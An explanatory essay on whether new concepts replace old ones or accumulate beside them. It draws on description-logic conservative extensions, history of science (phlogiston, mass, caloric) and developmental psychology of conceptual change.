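# Ontology shifts and ontology additions: whether new concepts replace old ones or accumulate beside them

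## What an ontology is and how it can change

A person who learns at school that tables consist of atoms still thinks about tables when she plans a dinner party, and wouldn't know how to plan one in terms of atoms. She has gained new concepts without losing any. In other cases, new concepts replace old ones. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained fire by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from anything that burned, but chemistry students today learn a theory of fire that doesn't include it. So when someone's picture of the world improves, the new concepts may join the old ones or replace them, and it is often hard to tell which has happened.

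An *ontology* is the stock of basic objects, properties and relations that an agent (a person, an animal or a computer program) uses to model the world. In philosophy, the word names the study of what there is. Computer scientists borrowed the word, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, they care less about what ultimately exists than about what a program has to assume exists for some practical purpose. A *concept* is one item in the stock, a way of telling the things that fall under it (tables, atoms, debts) from everything else.

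A word can stay the same while the concept it labels changes. Programmers call this concept drift. For example, when several people work on the same code for years, the meaning of the label "customer" can slowly change. The continued use of a word is therefore weak evidence that its original concept has survived.

In an *ontology addition*, the agent gains concepts and keeps the ones it had. In an *ontology shift*, also called replacement, the agent drops or redefines old concepts and uses others in their place. *Refinement* splits one concept into several finer ones, as when physicists distinguished heat from temperature. Whether it is an addition or a shift depends on what happens to the original concept. In *coexistence*, an agent holds an old and a new concept of the same thing, and both can affect its judgement.

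### Changing a concept and changing a belief

Most learning changes a person's beliefs without changing her concepts. Someone who finds out that the table in the hall is oak, or that it costs more than she thought, can state her new belief in concepts she already had. Conceptual change lets people form beliefs they could not have formed before. A person without the concept of an atom cannot be wrong about how many atoms the table contains, because she cannot form an opinion about it.

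Knowledge engineers, who write ontologies so that machines can reason with them, make this distinction compactly. *Ontology change* (Flouris, Manakanatas and colleagues, 2008), a survey of the field, treats an ontology as a pair ⟨S, A⟩, where S is the vocabulary and A is a set of axioms that specify how to interpret it. An ontology of furniture might have the vocabulary "table", "leg" and "furniture", with two axioms: every table is a piece of furniture, and every table has a leg. Adding "atom" enlarges S, while giving up the second axiom after seeing a table that hangs from the ceiling on chains changes only A.

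The line between changing beliefs and changing concepts is less clear than the notation suggests, because the axioms both record what the agent takes to be true and fix what its words mean. If somebody stops believing that every table has a leg, she may have changed her mind about tables or changed what she means by "table", and the pair ⟨S, A⟩ doesn't settle which. Conceptual change is clear when S changes, but whether a change in A alone counts is open to argument. Flouris and colleagues accept some of this difficulty. They point out that most of the philosophical problems in the theory of belief revision, which deals with how to fit new information into an existing body of beliefs, also arise when revising an ontology.

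They also list reasons for revising an ontology, only some of which involve learning in the ordinary sense. The world may have changed. The engineers may have found a mistake in their original design, want to look at the same domain from another angle, or have to combine their ontology with somebody else's.

### A strict test for a pure addition

An engineer who extends a large, well-tested ontology usually wants the existing part to stay unchanged. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed checking this with a notion from mathematical logic, the *conservative extension*. An ontology T′, made by adding axioms to an ontology T, with or without new words, is a conservative extension of T if every statement in T's vocabulary that follows from T′ already followed from T. T′ can have any number of new consequences, but each must use at least one new word.

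Their example is an ontology of web services with one axiom, which says that every web service has a provider, an input and an output. A developer adds a special kind, "my web service", which takes an integer and an array (a list of values) as inputs, and she adds that no integer is an array. This passes because nothing new follows about web services in general. Next she adds that her service also takes a user ID, and that a user ID is neither an integer nor an array. This fails when compared with the ontology just before the change, because it rules out a "my web service" whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which was possible until then. Ghilardi and colleagues use the term "witness concept" for a description like this that was possible before the change but is impossible after it. The developer may have intended exactly this result, so the witness concept is only a guide to what she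 might check.

Adding a new word that is explicitly defined in old words never changes which statements in the old vocabulary follow from an ontology. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018) give a short proof in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*. Suppose a statement in the old vocabulary does not follow from the old ontology. Then there is a possible situation in which all the old axioms hold and the statement is false. Let the new word name whatever its definition picks out in that situation. The definition is then true, and the old words still apply to the same things, so the old axioms still hold and the statement is still false. The statement therefore does not follow from the extended ontology either.

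Adding a new word to an ontology without fully defining it can have unintended effects. Botoeva and colleagues start from an ontology in which humans eat something, plants grow in some area, and anything vegetarian is healthy. They then add the word "food" with two axioms: every human eats some food, and any food that is a plant is vegetarian. Although neither axiom mentions health, it now follows that a human who eats only plants eats something healthy. This claim uses only the old words, but the old ontology left it open.

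There is also a stricter version of the test, which compares situations instead of statements. Logicians call a situation in which all the axioms hold a *model*. In the definition that *Description Logics with Abstraction and Refinement* (2023) uses, the new vocabulary must contain the old one, every model of the new ontology must be a model of the old one, and for every model of the old ontology there must be a model of the new one in which all the old words apply to the same things as before. An extension that passes this version also passes the version about statements. The converse does not hold, because a language can be too poor to express a difference that is really there. Suppose that every parent has a child, and someone adds that every parent has a child with freckles and a child without. It follows that every parent has at least two children. In a language that cannot count, no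 statement about parents and children brings this out, and the extension passes. In a language with numbers it fails. (The freckles are an illustration; Botoeva and colleagues make the point with letters.)

The test is limited because whether an addition counts as pure depends partly on what the agent can express. If its language grows richer, the agent may discover that an addition it had thought pure was not.

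### Isotope, jade and phlogiston

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. As a bare definition, the word passes the test by the argument just given, since "atom", "element" and "mass" were all in use before it. But chemists adopted the word because some elements do have isotopes, which means that some elements have atoms of different mass. John Dalton's atomic theory, from the early nineteenth century, held that all atoms of an element have the same mass. If both claims stay in, the ontology is contradictory and everything follows from it, so the addition fails the test as badly as possible. To remove the contradiction, chemists had to withdraw Dalton's claim. They also had to reinterpret "atomic weight". The atomic weight of chlorine, about 35.45, had looked like the weight of each chlorine atom, but it turned out to be an average over a mixture of atoms with masses close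 to 35 and 37. "Isotope" is one of the best examples of an addition in the history of science, yet it still caused a small shift in the meaning of "atomic weight".

Jade is an example of refinement. Nineteenth-century mineralogists found that the stones called jade belong to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The split alone consists of three axioms: jadeite and nephrite are both jade, all jade is one or the other, and nothing is both. It passes even the stricter test, because in any situation that fits the old axioms, we can call all the jade "jadeite" and let "nephrite" apply to nothing. All three axioms then hold, and every old word still applies to the same things. This works because the three axioms contain almost no information. Once the mineralogist adds that both kinds exist and that jadeite is denser, it follows that some jade is denser than other jade. That statement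 uses only old words, and the old ontology may well have left it open. If the old ontology contained an axiom that all jade has the same chemical composition, the mineralogist must drop that axiom.

The test does not apply to dropping "phlogiston", because that is not an extension. A reply in *Monotonicity and Conservative extension Of OWL 2 DL*, a mailing-list thread on ontology languages, explains that in the usual logics, adding axioms to a set never removes any of its consequences. Dropping phlogiston does remove some, such as the claim that a burning candle gives it off.

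Logicians have an operation called *forgetting* for removing a word from an ontology. As Botoeva and colleagues describe it, forgetting eliminates the unwanted word and keeps everything the old ontology implied about the remaining ones. Chemists gave up more than this when they dropped the word "phlogiston". Forgetting would have kept the consequence that a metal gives something off when it burns, without naming what it gives off. Chemists rejected that consequence too, and claimed instead that the metal takes something in from the air.

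### Why the difference is one of degree

Even the table example fails the strict test. Someone who learns about atoms, and about what oxygen does in a fire, can work out that the smoke, gas and ash from a burnt table together weigh more than the table did. She could have understood that claim beforehand, but she would probably have denied it. New concepts are useful largely because they change what people can conclude about familiar things, so an addition that passes the test is nearly always either just an abbreviation or a term that has not yet helped anyone reach a new conclusion.

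Engineers have a looser test, which is useful if the strict one rules out nearly everything. Ghilardi and colleagues let the developer choose part of the vocabulary to protect, such as a core of very general terms, and apply the test only to that part. New consequences are acceptable elsewhere. For example, SNOMED CT, a widely used medical ontology, has more than 300,000 concept names. Botoeva and colleagues imagine somebody who adds 50 more and wants a guarantee that unrelated parts of the vocabulary keep their meaning, even if other parts change.

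The same paper defines the difference between two ontologies as the set of all statements, in a chosen vocabulary, that follow from the new one and not from the old. The size of this set doesn't measure the amount of conceptual change, because a single new consequence implies infinitely many weaker ones. It is more useful to ask how much of the old vocabulary the change affects, and whether the agent must retract old statements or only add new ones in its old words. By both measures, adding the density of jadeite is a mild change. The discovery of isotopes was a larger one because it forced a retraction, though it left most of chemistry intact. Abandoning phlogiston was close to the most extreme kind of change.

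The test also takes a lot of computation, even for ontologies written out in full. Description logics are formal languages for stating how categories relate, and ALC is a basic one with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". Ghilardi and colleagues proved that for ALC the worst-case running time grows as an exponential of an exponential of the input's size. Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007) showed in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* that no algorithm can decide the question for one richer logic, and that the stricter version, about models, is undecidable even in ALC. People have no list of axioms in their heads to give such an algorithm, so for human concepts we can reason with the conservative extension as a standard but shouldn't expect to measure it.

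### Retention, recoverability and use

The test compares two sets of axioms. For an actual learner, whether an old concept "survived" can mean three different things, and much confusion comes from not distinguishing them. *Retention* is whether the learner still represents the old concept. *Recoverability* is whether the old concept can be computed from the new ones, even if the learner no longer represents it separately. *Use* is whether the old concept still affects what the learner infers, chooses or does.

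| Retained | Recoverable from the new concepts | In use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, roughly | Yes | "Table", for a person who has learned about atoms |
| Yes | Yes | No | "Planet" in the sense that included Pluto, for an astronomer who follows the 2006 definition |
| Yes | No | Yes | An "unlucky" seat, for a gambler who has studied probability and still avoids it |
| Yes | No | No | "Phlogiston", for a historian of chemistry |
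| No | Yes | Yes | "Child", in a ticket system that stores only dates of birth and works out the fare from them |
| No | Yes | No | "Jade", in a catalogue that lists jadeite and nephrite and has no entry for the two together |
| No | No | No | "Divorced", in a register whose clerks merged it with "single" and destroyed the old forms |

The remaining combination, a concept still in use that is neither retained nor recoverable, is impossible under these definitions, but a habit can continue after the concept behind it is lost. For example, a village may keep avoiding a well long after everyone has forgotten what was supposed to live there.

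Some of these entries are less certain than they look. The first row needs the word "roughly" because, although a complete description of the atoms in a room presumably settles where the tables are, nobody has written down the rule for getting from one to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a similar problem among the open problems of formal ontology, asking at what point a part of a cake stops being cake and starts being a sugar molecule. Retention is not always a yes-or-no matter either, since the ticket system has the concept "child" in its rules but not in its records.

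Historians can keep the concept of phlogiston without believing that phlogiston exists, because having a concept does not require thinking that anything falls under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses unicorns to distinguish strong commitments from weak ones. The statement that there is a unicorn, ∃x unicorn(x), is a strong commitment because it requires a unicorn to exist. The statement that any unicorn has a horn is a weak commitment, and it stays true in a world without unicorns. Similarly, a historian can hold that phlogiston, if it existed, would leave a candle as it burned, without using the concept to predict anything.

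Whether an old concept can be recovered depends on whether it was split or merged. A catalogue that splits "jade" into "jadeite" and "nephrite" can drop the original word without losing information, since anyone who wants it back can define it as "jadeite or nephrite". But once the clerks have merged "single" and "divorced" into "unmarried", no definition in terms of "unmarried" will separate them again. So a learner whose concepts only get finer can always recover her earlier ones. Real learning involves both splitting and merging, and adopting a better theory often means giving up a distinction that turned out not to be real.

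Engineers sometimes deliberately provide for both the retention and the use of an old ontology. In *ontology versioning*, one of the ten branches of ontology change that Flouris and colleagues describe, the old version stays available alongside the new one. Each program that depends on the ontology gets the version it needs and moves to the newer one at its own pace, if at all. Whether something similar happens in human minds is a question for experiments. Asking people to define an old concept tests only whether they retain it. To test whether they still use it, researchers have to observe their judgments and decisions, preferably when they have no time to think.

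### What different fields mean by an "ontological shift"

Much of the vocabulary in this area is unsettled. Flouris and colleagues wrote their survey partly because researchers on ontology change were using the same terms for different things, even within one discipline. The worst conflict in usage is between psychology and research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.

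The psychologist Michelene Chi uses "ontological shift" to mean moving a thing from one category to another. Chi and Hausmann (2003), in *Do Radical Discoveries Require Ontological Shifts?*, give the example of children who think whales are fish and then learn that they are mammals. In a harder case, students think of heat as a substance that a cup can keep in or let out, when they should think of it as a process that emerges from the motion of many molecules. Redescribing a thing in terms of its parts does not count. Someone who explains a sewing machine by what its thread and needle do describes it at a lower level but keeps it in the same category. By this standard, learning that tables consist of atoms is not an ontological shift, and neither is splitting jade into subtypes.

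A child who learns that whales are mammals rather than fish doesn't need new vocabulary, because the child already had "whale", "fish" and "mammal" before the lesson. In terms of ⟨S, A⟩, one axiom about whales changes and S stays the same, so the case could pass for an ordinary change of belief. With heat, however, Chi and Hausmann think that many students cannot reclassify it because they lack the category of emergent processes. If they are right, an ontology addition has to come before the shift.

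In alignment writing, the phrase usually refers to a change in the basic terms of an agent's whole model of the world. The standard example is Peter de Blanc's (2011) agent, which starts with a world model built from atoms and later adopts one built on quantum mechanics. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model, which may not refer to them at all. This is a problem for an agent whose goal mentions atoms. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature appeared, uses its title phrase for what such an agent goes through and gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God. De Blanc's case assumes that retention fails, but recoverability may still hold, since a quantum model with no term for atoms may contain enough information to work out where they are.

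"Ontology" is also commonly used more loosely on the same sites. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* uses it to mean the way a whole research community thinks about its subject, and describes progress as building up a rival ontology until it can replace the dominant one. This view is close to Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions and has little to do with vocabularies and axioms.

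This report uses *category shift* for Chi's sense and *ontology shift* for a change in which old concepts are dropped or redefined and others are used in their place. An experiment in which students learn to put heat in a different category is evidence about category shifts. Whether it is also relevant to agents that lose a concept entirely depends on what happened to the students' old concept of heat, which the reclassification alone doesn't show.

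## From 1962 to the 1990s: the view that new concepts replace old ones

For about thirty years, the leading theories of conceptual change held that new concepts replace old ones. Philosophers of science first developed the idea to describe scientific communities, and psychologists then applied it to students and children. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each published a version of it in 1962. Both described the concepts of successive theories as *incommensurable*, a word from geometry for lengths with no common measure, such as the side and the diagonal of a square.

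They were arguing against the logical positivists, philosophers who wanted to rebuild science from observation and formal logic. Arabatzis and Kindi explain in *The Problem of Conceptual Change in the Philosophy and History of Science* that the positivists expected scientists to define each new term, at least partly, in words they already had. Ernest Nagel, who worked in the same tradition, thought that scientists could deduce an older theory, such as Newton's mechanics, from its successor. If so, scientific progress consists almost entirely of additions.

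### Kuhn's argument against accumulation

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) admitted that a purely cumulative science is logically possible. For example, astronomers could find life in some obscure part of the galaxy without giving up anything they believed. But he thought unexpected discoveries hardly ever fit in so easily. He argued that scientists look for a new theory only when the existing one repeatedly fails to explain some observation, and that the new theory helps only if it makes different predictions. The two theories then can't both be true, so anyone who accepts the new one has to reject the old one.

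Kuhn argued that even some apparent additions replaced older concepts. In his account, the conservation of energy came out of a conflict between Newton's mechanics and the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid. Physicists could accept energy conservation only after they had rejected caloric, although today it looks like an addition to mechanics, chemistry and the study of heat. Kuhn also noted that one discovery can be an addition for some scientists and a replacement for others. Astronomers could add X-rays to what they already knew, while physicists who worked on radiation had to revise their expectations.

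In the ⟨S, A⟩ notation, this argument shows that scientists have to withdraw an axiom from A, as chemists withdrew Dalton's claim about atomic masses, but not that they lose anything from the vocabulary S. Kuhn's history is also open to dispute. In *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences*, McAllister (2026) believes that wholesale replacements do happen, but he cites recent quantitative work suggesting that many supposed revolutions were gradual. Kuhn needed a separate argument about meaning to show that the concepts themselves change, and his main example was mass.

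### Mass in Newton and Einstein

In Newton's mechanics, the momentum *p* of a body is its mass *m* times its velocity *v*, and *m* stays the same however fast the body moves. In Einstein's special relativity,

*p* = *m*₀*v* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light and *m*₀ is the *rest mass*, the mass the body has when it isn't moving. If *v* is much smaller than *c*, the square root is almost 1 and the formula is almost Newton's. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the sun, about 30 kilometres per second, the two formulas differ by five parts in a billion. At 60% of the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives 25% more momentum.

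Kuhn argued that the derivation of Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's is spurious. In his view, it produces equations that look like Newton's, but their symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. Newtonian mass, for example, is conserved, while Einstein's mass is convertible with energy. To turn the equations into Newton's laws, we would have to change what *m* means, so we would not have derived those laws from Einstein's theory.

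Kuhn still thought Newton's concepts were useful. He agreed that the derivation explains why Newton's laws had seemed to work, and that it justifies a driver in acting as though she lived in a Newtonian universe. He denied that Newton's concepts are strictly recoverable from Einstein's, but he accepted that people can go on using them, a point his critics and some of his admirers often missed.

Feyerabend claimed more generally that the meaning of a scientific term depends on the theory that contains it. In 1965 he proposed a test, by which the meanings of old terms change if the new theory implies that nothing falls under any of the old concepts, or if it changes the system of classes instead of just describing the members of existing classes. Once jadeite and nephrite are separate classes, learning that jadeite is denser would only describe their members. Feyerabend also thought that changes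 of meaning were desirable, because scientists who kept all their meanings fixed would never have the revolutions that knowledge requires.

### Objections to incommensurability

Peter Achinstein pointed out that if two theories give their words different meanings, they can't contradict each other. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus without radiating, which is impossible under classical electromagnetism. But if "electron" means one thing to Bohr and something else to a classical physicist, they are talking about different subjects and don't disagree. This is a particular problem for Kuhn, because his case for replacement depended on the old and new theories being incompatible.

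Dudley Shapere complained that neither Kuhn nor Feyerabend had explained what belongs to a term's meaning and what is only a belief about the thing it names. The same difficulty arose earlier with axioms, which both state what an agent believes and fix what its words mean. Feyerabend's test doesn't remove the difficulty because, as Shapere observed, scientists often classify things for practical reasons and can choose classes that survive almost any change of theory.

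Donald Davidson objected that Kuhn himself could explain superseded theories in modern English. He suggested that scientists on either side of a revolution might be "only words apart". Kuhn later replied that a historian learns an old vocabulary as one learns a second language, and that bilingual people often understand sentences they can't translate. This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for replacement. If a historian can be bilingual, then one person can hold incommensurable concepts at the same time, and a physicist who learned Newton before Einstein might be bilingual too. Kuhn also came to insist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* reports, that incommensurable theories can still be compared. He increasingly attributed incommensurability to differences in how theories sort things into kinds, such as chemical elements.

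McAllister suggests how comparison is possible. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a magnetic needle. André-Marie Ampère explained the effect by a force law and Michael Faraday later explained it by fields, but physicists did not fully absorb it into a theory of electromagnetism until the 1880s. Throughout that time, anybody with a battery, a wire and a compass could produce the effect. McAllister thinks physicists can replace their basic categories completely because they have ways of finding the phenomenon again that don't depend on those categories. He doubts that anthropologists can do the same with a rite of passage, because without the participants' own understanding of it there would be only people washing and cutting hair.

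Some philosophers deny that even the example of mass supports incommensurability. Yang (2021) argues this, taking inspiration from Einstein, who wrote that general relativity "modified Newton's theory only slightly". Einstein's opinion is not strong evidence, because a theory can change predictions slightly while changing meanings a lot, which is roughly what Kuhn believed had happened.

### What the old words referred to

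Israel Scheffler suggested that philosophers should focus more on what words refer to and less on the ideas people associate with them. A painter and a zoologist may have different ideas of Bucephalus, Alexander the Great's horse, and still be talking about the same horse. Likewise, if Newton and Einstein were talking about the same property of bodies, they could disagree about it.

But it isn't obvious which property Newton meant by "mass". Relativity has two candidates, the rest mass *m*₀ and the *relativistic mass* *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which grows with speed. Physicists still disagree about whether both should be called mass. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, defends the relativistic kind against what he regards as an inexplicable campaign to get rid of it.

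Hartry Field (1973) concluded that there is no fact of the matter about whether a Newtonian's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. In his view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the word *partially referred* to both quantities and determinately to neither. Field counted a Newtonian statement as true if it holds on both readings, false if it fails on both, and otherwise as having no definite truth value. "Momentum is mass times velocity" holds for relativistic mass but not for rest mass, while "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" holds for rest mass but not for relativistic mass. Neither statement has a definite truth value, but a statement joining them with "and" is false, because neither quantity has both properties. "A loaded cart has more mass than the same cart empty" is true on both readings, if the cart's speed is the same in each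 case.

On Field's account, Einstein's revolution resembles the splitting of "jade" into "jadeite" and "nephrite", except that the old concept is harder to define in terms of the new ones. Newtonian mass was supposed to be a single quantity with both properties, so "rest mass or relativistic mass" doesn't define it the way "jadeite or nephrite" defines jade.

Philip Kitcher studied a case in which an old term was even more defective. In 1774, Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned brightly. He called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without its phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so no gas fits the description in the sense he intended. Yet when Priestley described how it felt to breathe the gas, he was surely talking about oxygen. Kitcher proposed that the term's reference varied from one use to the next. It referred to oxygen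 when Priestley meant the gas in his apparatus, and to nothing when he meant air that had lost its phlogiston.

But Priestley presumably often meant both at once, since he thought they were the same. Kitcher needs a principled way to sort one use from another, and it isn't clear that the historical record can supply one. The same problem comes up with "phlogiston" itself. Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, argues that the word sometimes referred to hydrogen, but that taking it to refer to free electrons would read later science into the past. The hydrogen reading has historical support, because in the 1780s Priestley and others identified phlogiston with the flammable gas we now call hydrogen.

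These replies show that Priestley and a modern chemist could talk about the same gas, but not that they had the same concept of it, or what happened to the old concept when a chemist changed sides. In *Conceptual Change*, Gouvêa and Brigandt criticise the causal theory, one branch of the turn to reference, on similar grounds. They think its supporters used it to defend scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true, and took little interest in how concepts had changed. The historical studies they review often describe one scientist using one concept with several meanings. Philipp Haueis calls such a concept a patchwork. A scientist could replace one patch and keep the others, in which case neither "replacement" nor "addition" would describe the whole concept.

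### Equations that survive their entities

John Worrall proposed in 1989 that scientists often keep a theory's equations when they give up its entities. This position is called *structural realism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, his main case was the change from Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory, in which light was a vibration in an elastic solid called the ether, to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field.

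Fresnel had worked out how much light a glass surface reflects. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface, the amplitude of the reflected wave is

−sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

times that of the incoming wave, where *i* and *r* are the angles that the incoming and refracted rays make with a line perpendicular to the surface. The same formula follows from Maxwell's theory. For Fresnel, the amplitude measured how far bits of ether moved, but for a modern physicist it measures the strength of an electric field. The ether is gone and the formula is still in optics textbooks.

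Caloric is a similar case. Suppose someone mixes a kilogram of water at 80 °C with two kilograms at 20 °C. The result has a temperature *T* of 40 °C, which follows from

*m*₁*s*₁(*T*₁ − *T*) = *m*₂*s*₂(*T* − *T*₂),

where *m* is the mass of each portion and *s* is its capacity for heat per kilogram. A caloric theorist justified this equation by saying that the fluid lost by the hot water must go into the cold water. Physicists now justify it by the conservation of energy. The two justifications come apart when friction produces heat. Workers who bore a cannon barrel can generate heat for as long as they keep drilling, and it's hard to explain that with a fluid that nobody can create.

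In an essay on their structural realism, Ladyman and Lorenzetti say that the caloric theory was partly correct and that later theories partly recovered it. Those theories recovered a pattern in how quantities relate, but not the fluid that caloric theorists believed in. Ladyman and Lorenzetti extend their view to Newtonian gravitational forces, which they count as real within the limited domain where Newton's theory works. On their view, a successful old concept often deserves a permanent place beside the new one, with a restriction on where to apply it.

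A common worry about such accounts is that it's easy to pick out the surviving parts of a theory in hindsight. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, suggests a test that, at least in physics, can be applied while the theory is still held, provided that physicists know the range of conditions in which it is accurate. By this test, a term refers successfully if physicists can specify its referent within that range.

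### From scientists to students

Kuhn thought that scientists learn their trade mainly by working through *exemplars*, model solutions to standard problems, rather than by memorising definitions. Bird (2012), in *What can cognitive science tell us about scientific revolutions?*, interprets this as training in habits of inference. A follower of Aristotle infers a cause whenever something moves, while a follower of Newton infers one only when the motion changes. Bird points out that physics students have to switch from the first way of inferring to the second. If he is right that these are habits, there is no reason to expect the old one to vanish as soon as a student accepts Newton's laws.

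At first, most psychologists and educators who took up Kuhn's ideas paid more attention to belief than to habit. In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), George Posner, Kenneth Strike, Peter Hewson and William Gertzog borrowed two terms from the psychologist Jean Piaget. In *assimilation*, students use their existing concepts to deal with something new. In *accommodation*, they have to replace or reorganise their central concepts, which Posner and colleagues compared to a scientific revolution.

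They listed four conditions for accommodation. The student must be dissatisfied with her present conception and must find the new one intelligible, initially plausible, and likely to be fruitful in dealing with further problems. Take a student who believes that things keep moving only while something pushes them. A teacher might show her a puck gliding across an air table, where it barely slows down. If she explains this by saying that the puck carries its push along with it, she has assimilated the demonstration into her existing belief. She has no reason to learn another explanation until she sees that hers fails.

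This theory describes when a reasonable person would change her mind, and it covers memory much less. A student could meet all four conditions, sincerely prefer Newton's account, and still have the old conception available in memory, in which case "replacement" would describe only what she endorses.

### Living things, heat and temperature

In *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), Susan Carey argued that young children understand animals by comparing them with people and explain eating or sleeping by what someone wants, with little idea of what a body needs. In one experiment, she taught children about an unfamiliar internal organ. Four-year-olds who learned that people have it tended to say that other animals have it too, but those who learned that dogs have it were much less likely to say that people do. This difference was smaller among older children and adults.

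Carey argued that by about age ten, children have a separate theory of biology. They have merged animals and plants into a new category, living things, and they distinguish being dead from never having been alive. She contrasted this with *enrichment*, in which children use concepts they already have to learn new facts or form new concepts. Other psychologists doubted that the change is so drastic. Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki argued that even preschool children have a biology of their own, in which food gives the body a kind of vital energy. If so, some of what Carey described as the formation of a new theory may be improvements to a theory children already had.

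Marianne Wiser and Carey (1983), in *When Heat and Temperature Were One*, looked for the same kind of change in history by studying the experimenters of the Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in seventeenth-century Florence. The Florentines did many experiments with thermometers, but Wiser and Carey concluded that they had one concept where physicists now have two, heat and temperature. The Florentines thought of hot and cold bodies as sources that act on other things with a certain strength, and their notion of heat combined features of an amount with features of an intensity.

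These features conflict. If you pour together two equal cups of water at 60 °C, the combined water has twice the heat of one cup but the same temperature. Someone with a single concept for both can't describe this, because the same quantity would have to double and stay the same. Melting ice is even harder to describe, because it absorbs heat without getting any warmer, as Joseph Black found in the eighteenth century. Black's distinction between heat and temperature made this observation easy to state.

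So the case of heat and temperature resembles Newtonian mass more than jade. A modern physicist can't define the Florentine concept as "heat or temperature", because the Florentines thought they were dealing with one thing. She can still learn how they used the word and predict what they would have said about an experiment. Wiser and Carey had done something like this. Their success makes it hard to argue that an adult can't hold the old concept alongside the modern ones, but it doesn't show whether anyone who hasn't studied the Florentines still has it.

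### Moving heat into another category

Michelene Chi argues that students have trouble with heat because they need to move it to a different category, which they can't do through small improvements to their existing concept. Chi and Hausmann identify fundamental categories by checking which descriptions make sense. "A heavy bee" is meaningful because a bee is the sort of thing that has weight, but a bee can't be an hour long. A war can last an hour but can't be red. When students treat heat as a substance, they give it many of the properties of substances, such as being able to leak out of a room.

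Students should understand heat flow as an emergent process, in which huge numbers of molecules collide randomly and independently, and energy spreads from hotter to colder places although nothing directs the molecules to produce this result. Students who have learned that "heat is molecular motion" often still imagine hot molecules travelling across the room, which is their old picture described in new words.

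Everyday experience doesn't correct the view of heat as a substance, partly because that view is good enough for most purposes. People who close a window "to keep the heat in" are doing the right thing. Changing categories also takes work afterwards, because the learner has to revise everything she had concluded from the old one, though the change itself may be easy. Chi and Hausmann note that adults who talk about "letting out" anger treat a mental state as a fluid without confusing anyone.

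This last observation is hard to reconcile with the view that new concepts replace old ones. If adults can classify anger as a fluid for the length of a sentence, they can presumably do the same with heat after a physics course. Chi and Hausmann are also somewhat inconsistent about what students believe at first. In some passages they say students think of heat as a substance, and in others they say students think of heat transfer as an ordinary chain of causes, which is already a process. A student might well do both, depending on the question, but then it is less clear that she has one misconception for a teacher to remove.

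### Children's models of the Earth

In *Mental Models of the Earth*, Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer (1992) studied how children understand the Earth's shape, a question to which almost every child eventually learns the accepted answer. They interviewed 60 American children aged roughly six to eleven, 20 each from the first, third and fifth grades. Besides asking whether the Earth is round, they had the children draw it, show where people live on it, and say where someone would end up after walking in a straight line for many days.

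About four-fifths of the children gave answers that fitted one of a few models. Fewer than half had the scientific model, a sphere with people living all around it, and it was much more common among the older children. Very few described a flat Earth. Most of the others had what Vosniadou and Brewer called *synthetic* models, which combine what adults say with what children already believe. In the *hollow sphere*, the Earth is a ball, but people live on flat ground inside it. In the *flattened sphere*, it is round at the sides and flat on top. Children with a *dual Earth* model believed in two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one where we live.

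Vosniadou and Brewer explained these models by two assumptions from everyday experience, that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. A child who holds both can't accept that people live on the underside of a ball, but she can accept the words "the Earth is round" if she imagines a flat place for people to stand.

Synthetic models are hard to class as either replacement or addition. The dual Earth is close to a pure addition, because the child gains a new object in the sky and can keep her old beliefs about the ground. She has also completely misunderstood the lesson. With the hollow sphere, the child changes her idea of the Earth's overall shape but keeps her idea of the surface under her feet, combining parts of the flat Earth she started with and the sphere her teacher described. Her original model is gone but the assumptions behind it remain, so whether the original concept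 "survived" depends on which of the two we mean.

Other psychologists questioned how common these models are. Michael Siegal, Gavin Nobes and their colleagues gave children ready-made models or pictures to choose from and found much less evidence that children think of the Earth as hollow or flattened. They suspected that the open questions had confused some children into inventing answers. Vosniadou replied that choosing the right globe from a set shows only that a child recognises it. Both points are reasonable. The dispute casts more doubt on the exact proportions in the 1992 study than on its broad finding that children can repeat "the Earth is round" without thinking of it as adults do.

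### Knowledge in pieces

Andrea diSessa doubted that novices have theories to replace. In *Knowledge in Pieces* (1988) and *Toward an Epistemology of Physics* (1993), he argued that their understanding of the physical world consists of many small, loosely connected expectations. He called these expectations *phenomenological primitives*, or p-prims, because people abstract them from ordinary experience and usually feel no need to explain them further.

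One p-prim is that more effort produces more of a result, and more resistance produces less. This works for pushing a heavy box but misleads people about vacuum cleaners. If you cover the nozzle, the motor's pitch rises, and people often say that the motor is working harder because something is blocking it. In fact the motor has less air to move, so it does less work and spins faster. These people have applied a useful expectation in the wrong place, rather than reasoned from a mistaken theory of vacuum cleaners. A slightly different question might have brought up a different expectation.

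For diSessa, learning physics therefore consists largely of reorganising p-prims. The same expectation about effort and resistance helps students understand electric circuits, where a higher voltage drives more current and a higher resistance reduces it. A teacher who tried to eliminate this p-prim would be removing something students need. An experienced physicist still has it, but she treats it as a hint about which law to apply and drops it if it conflicts with the law.

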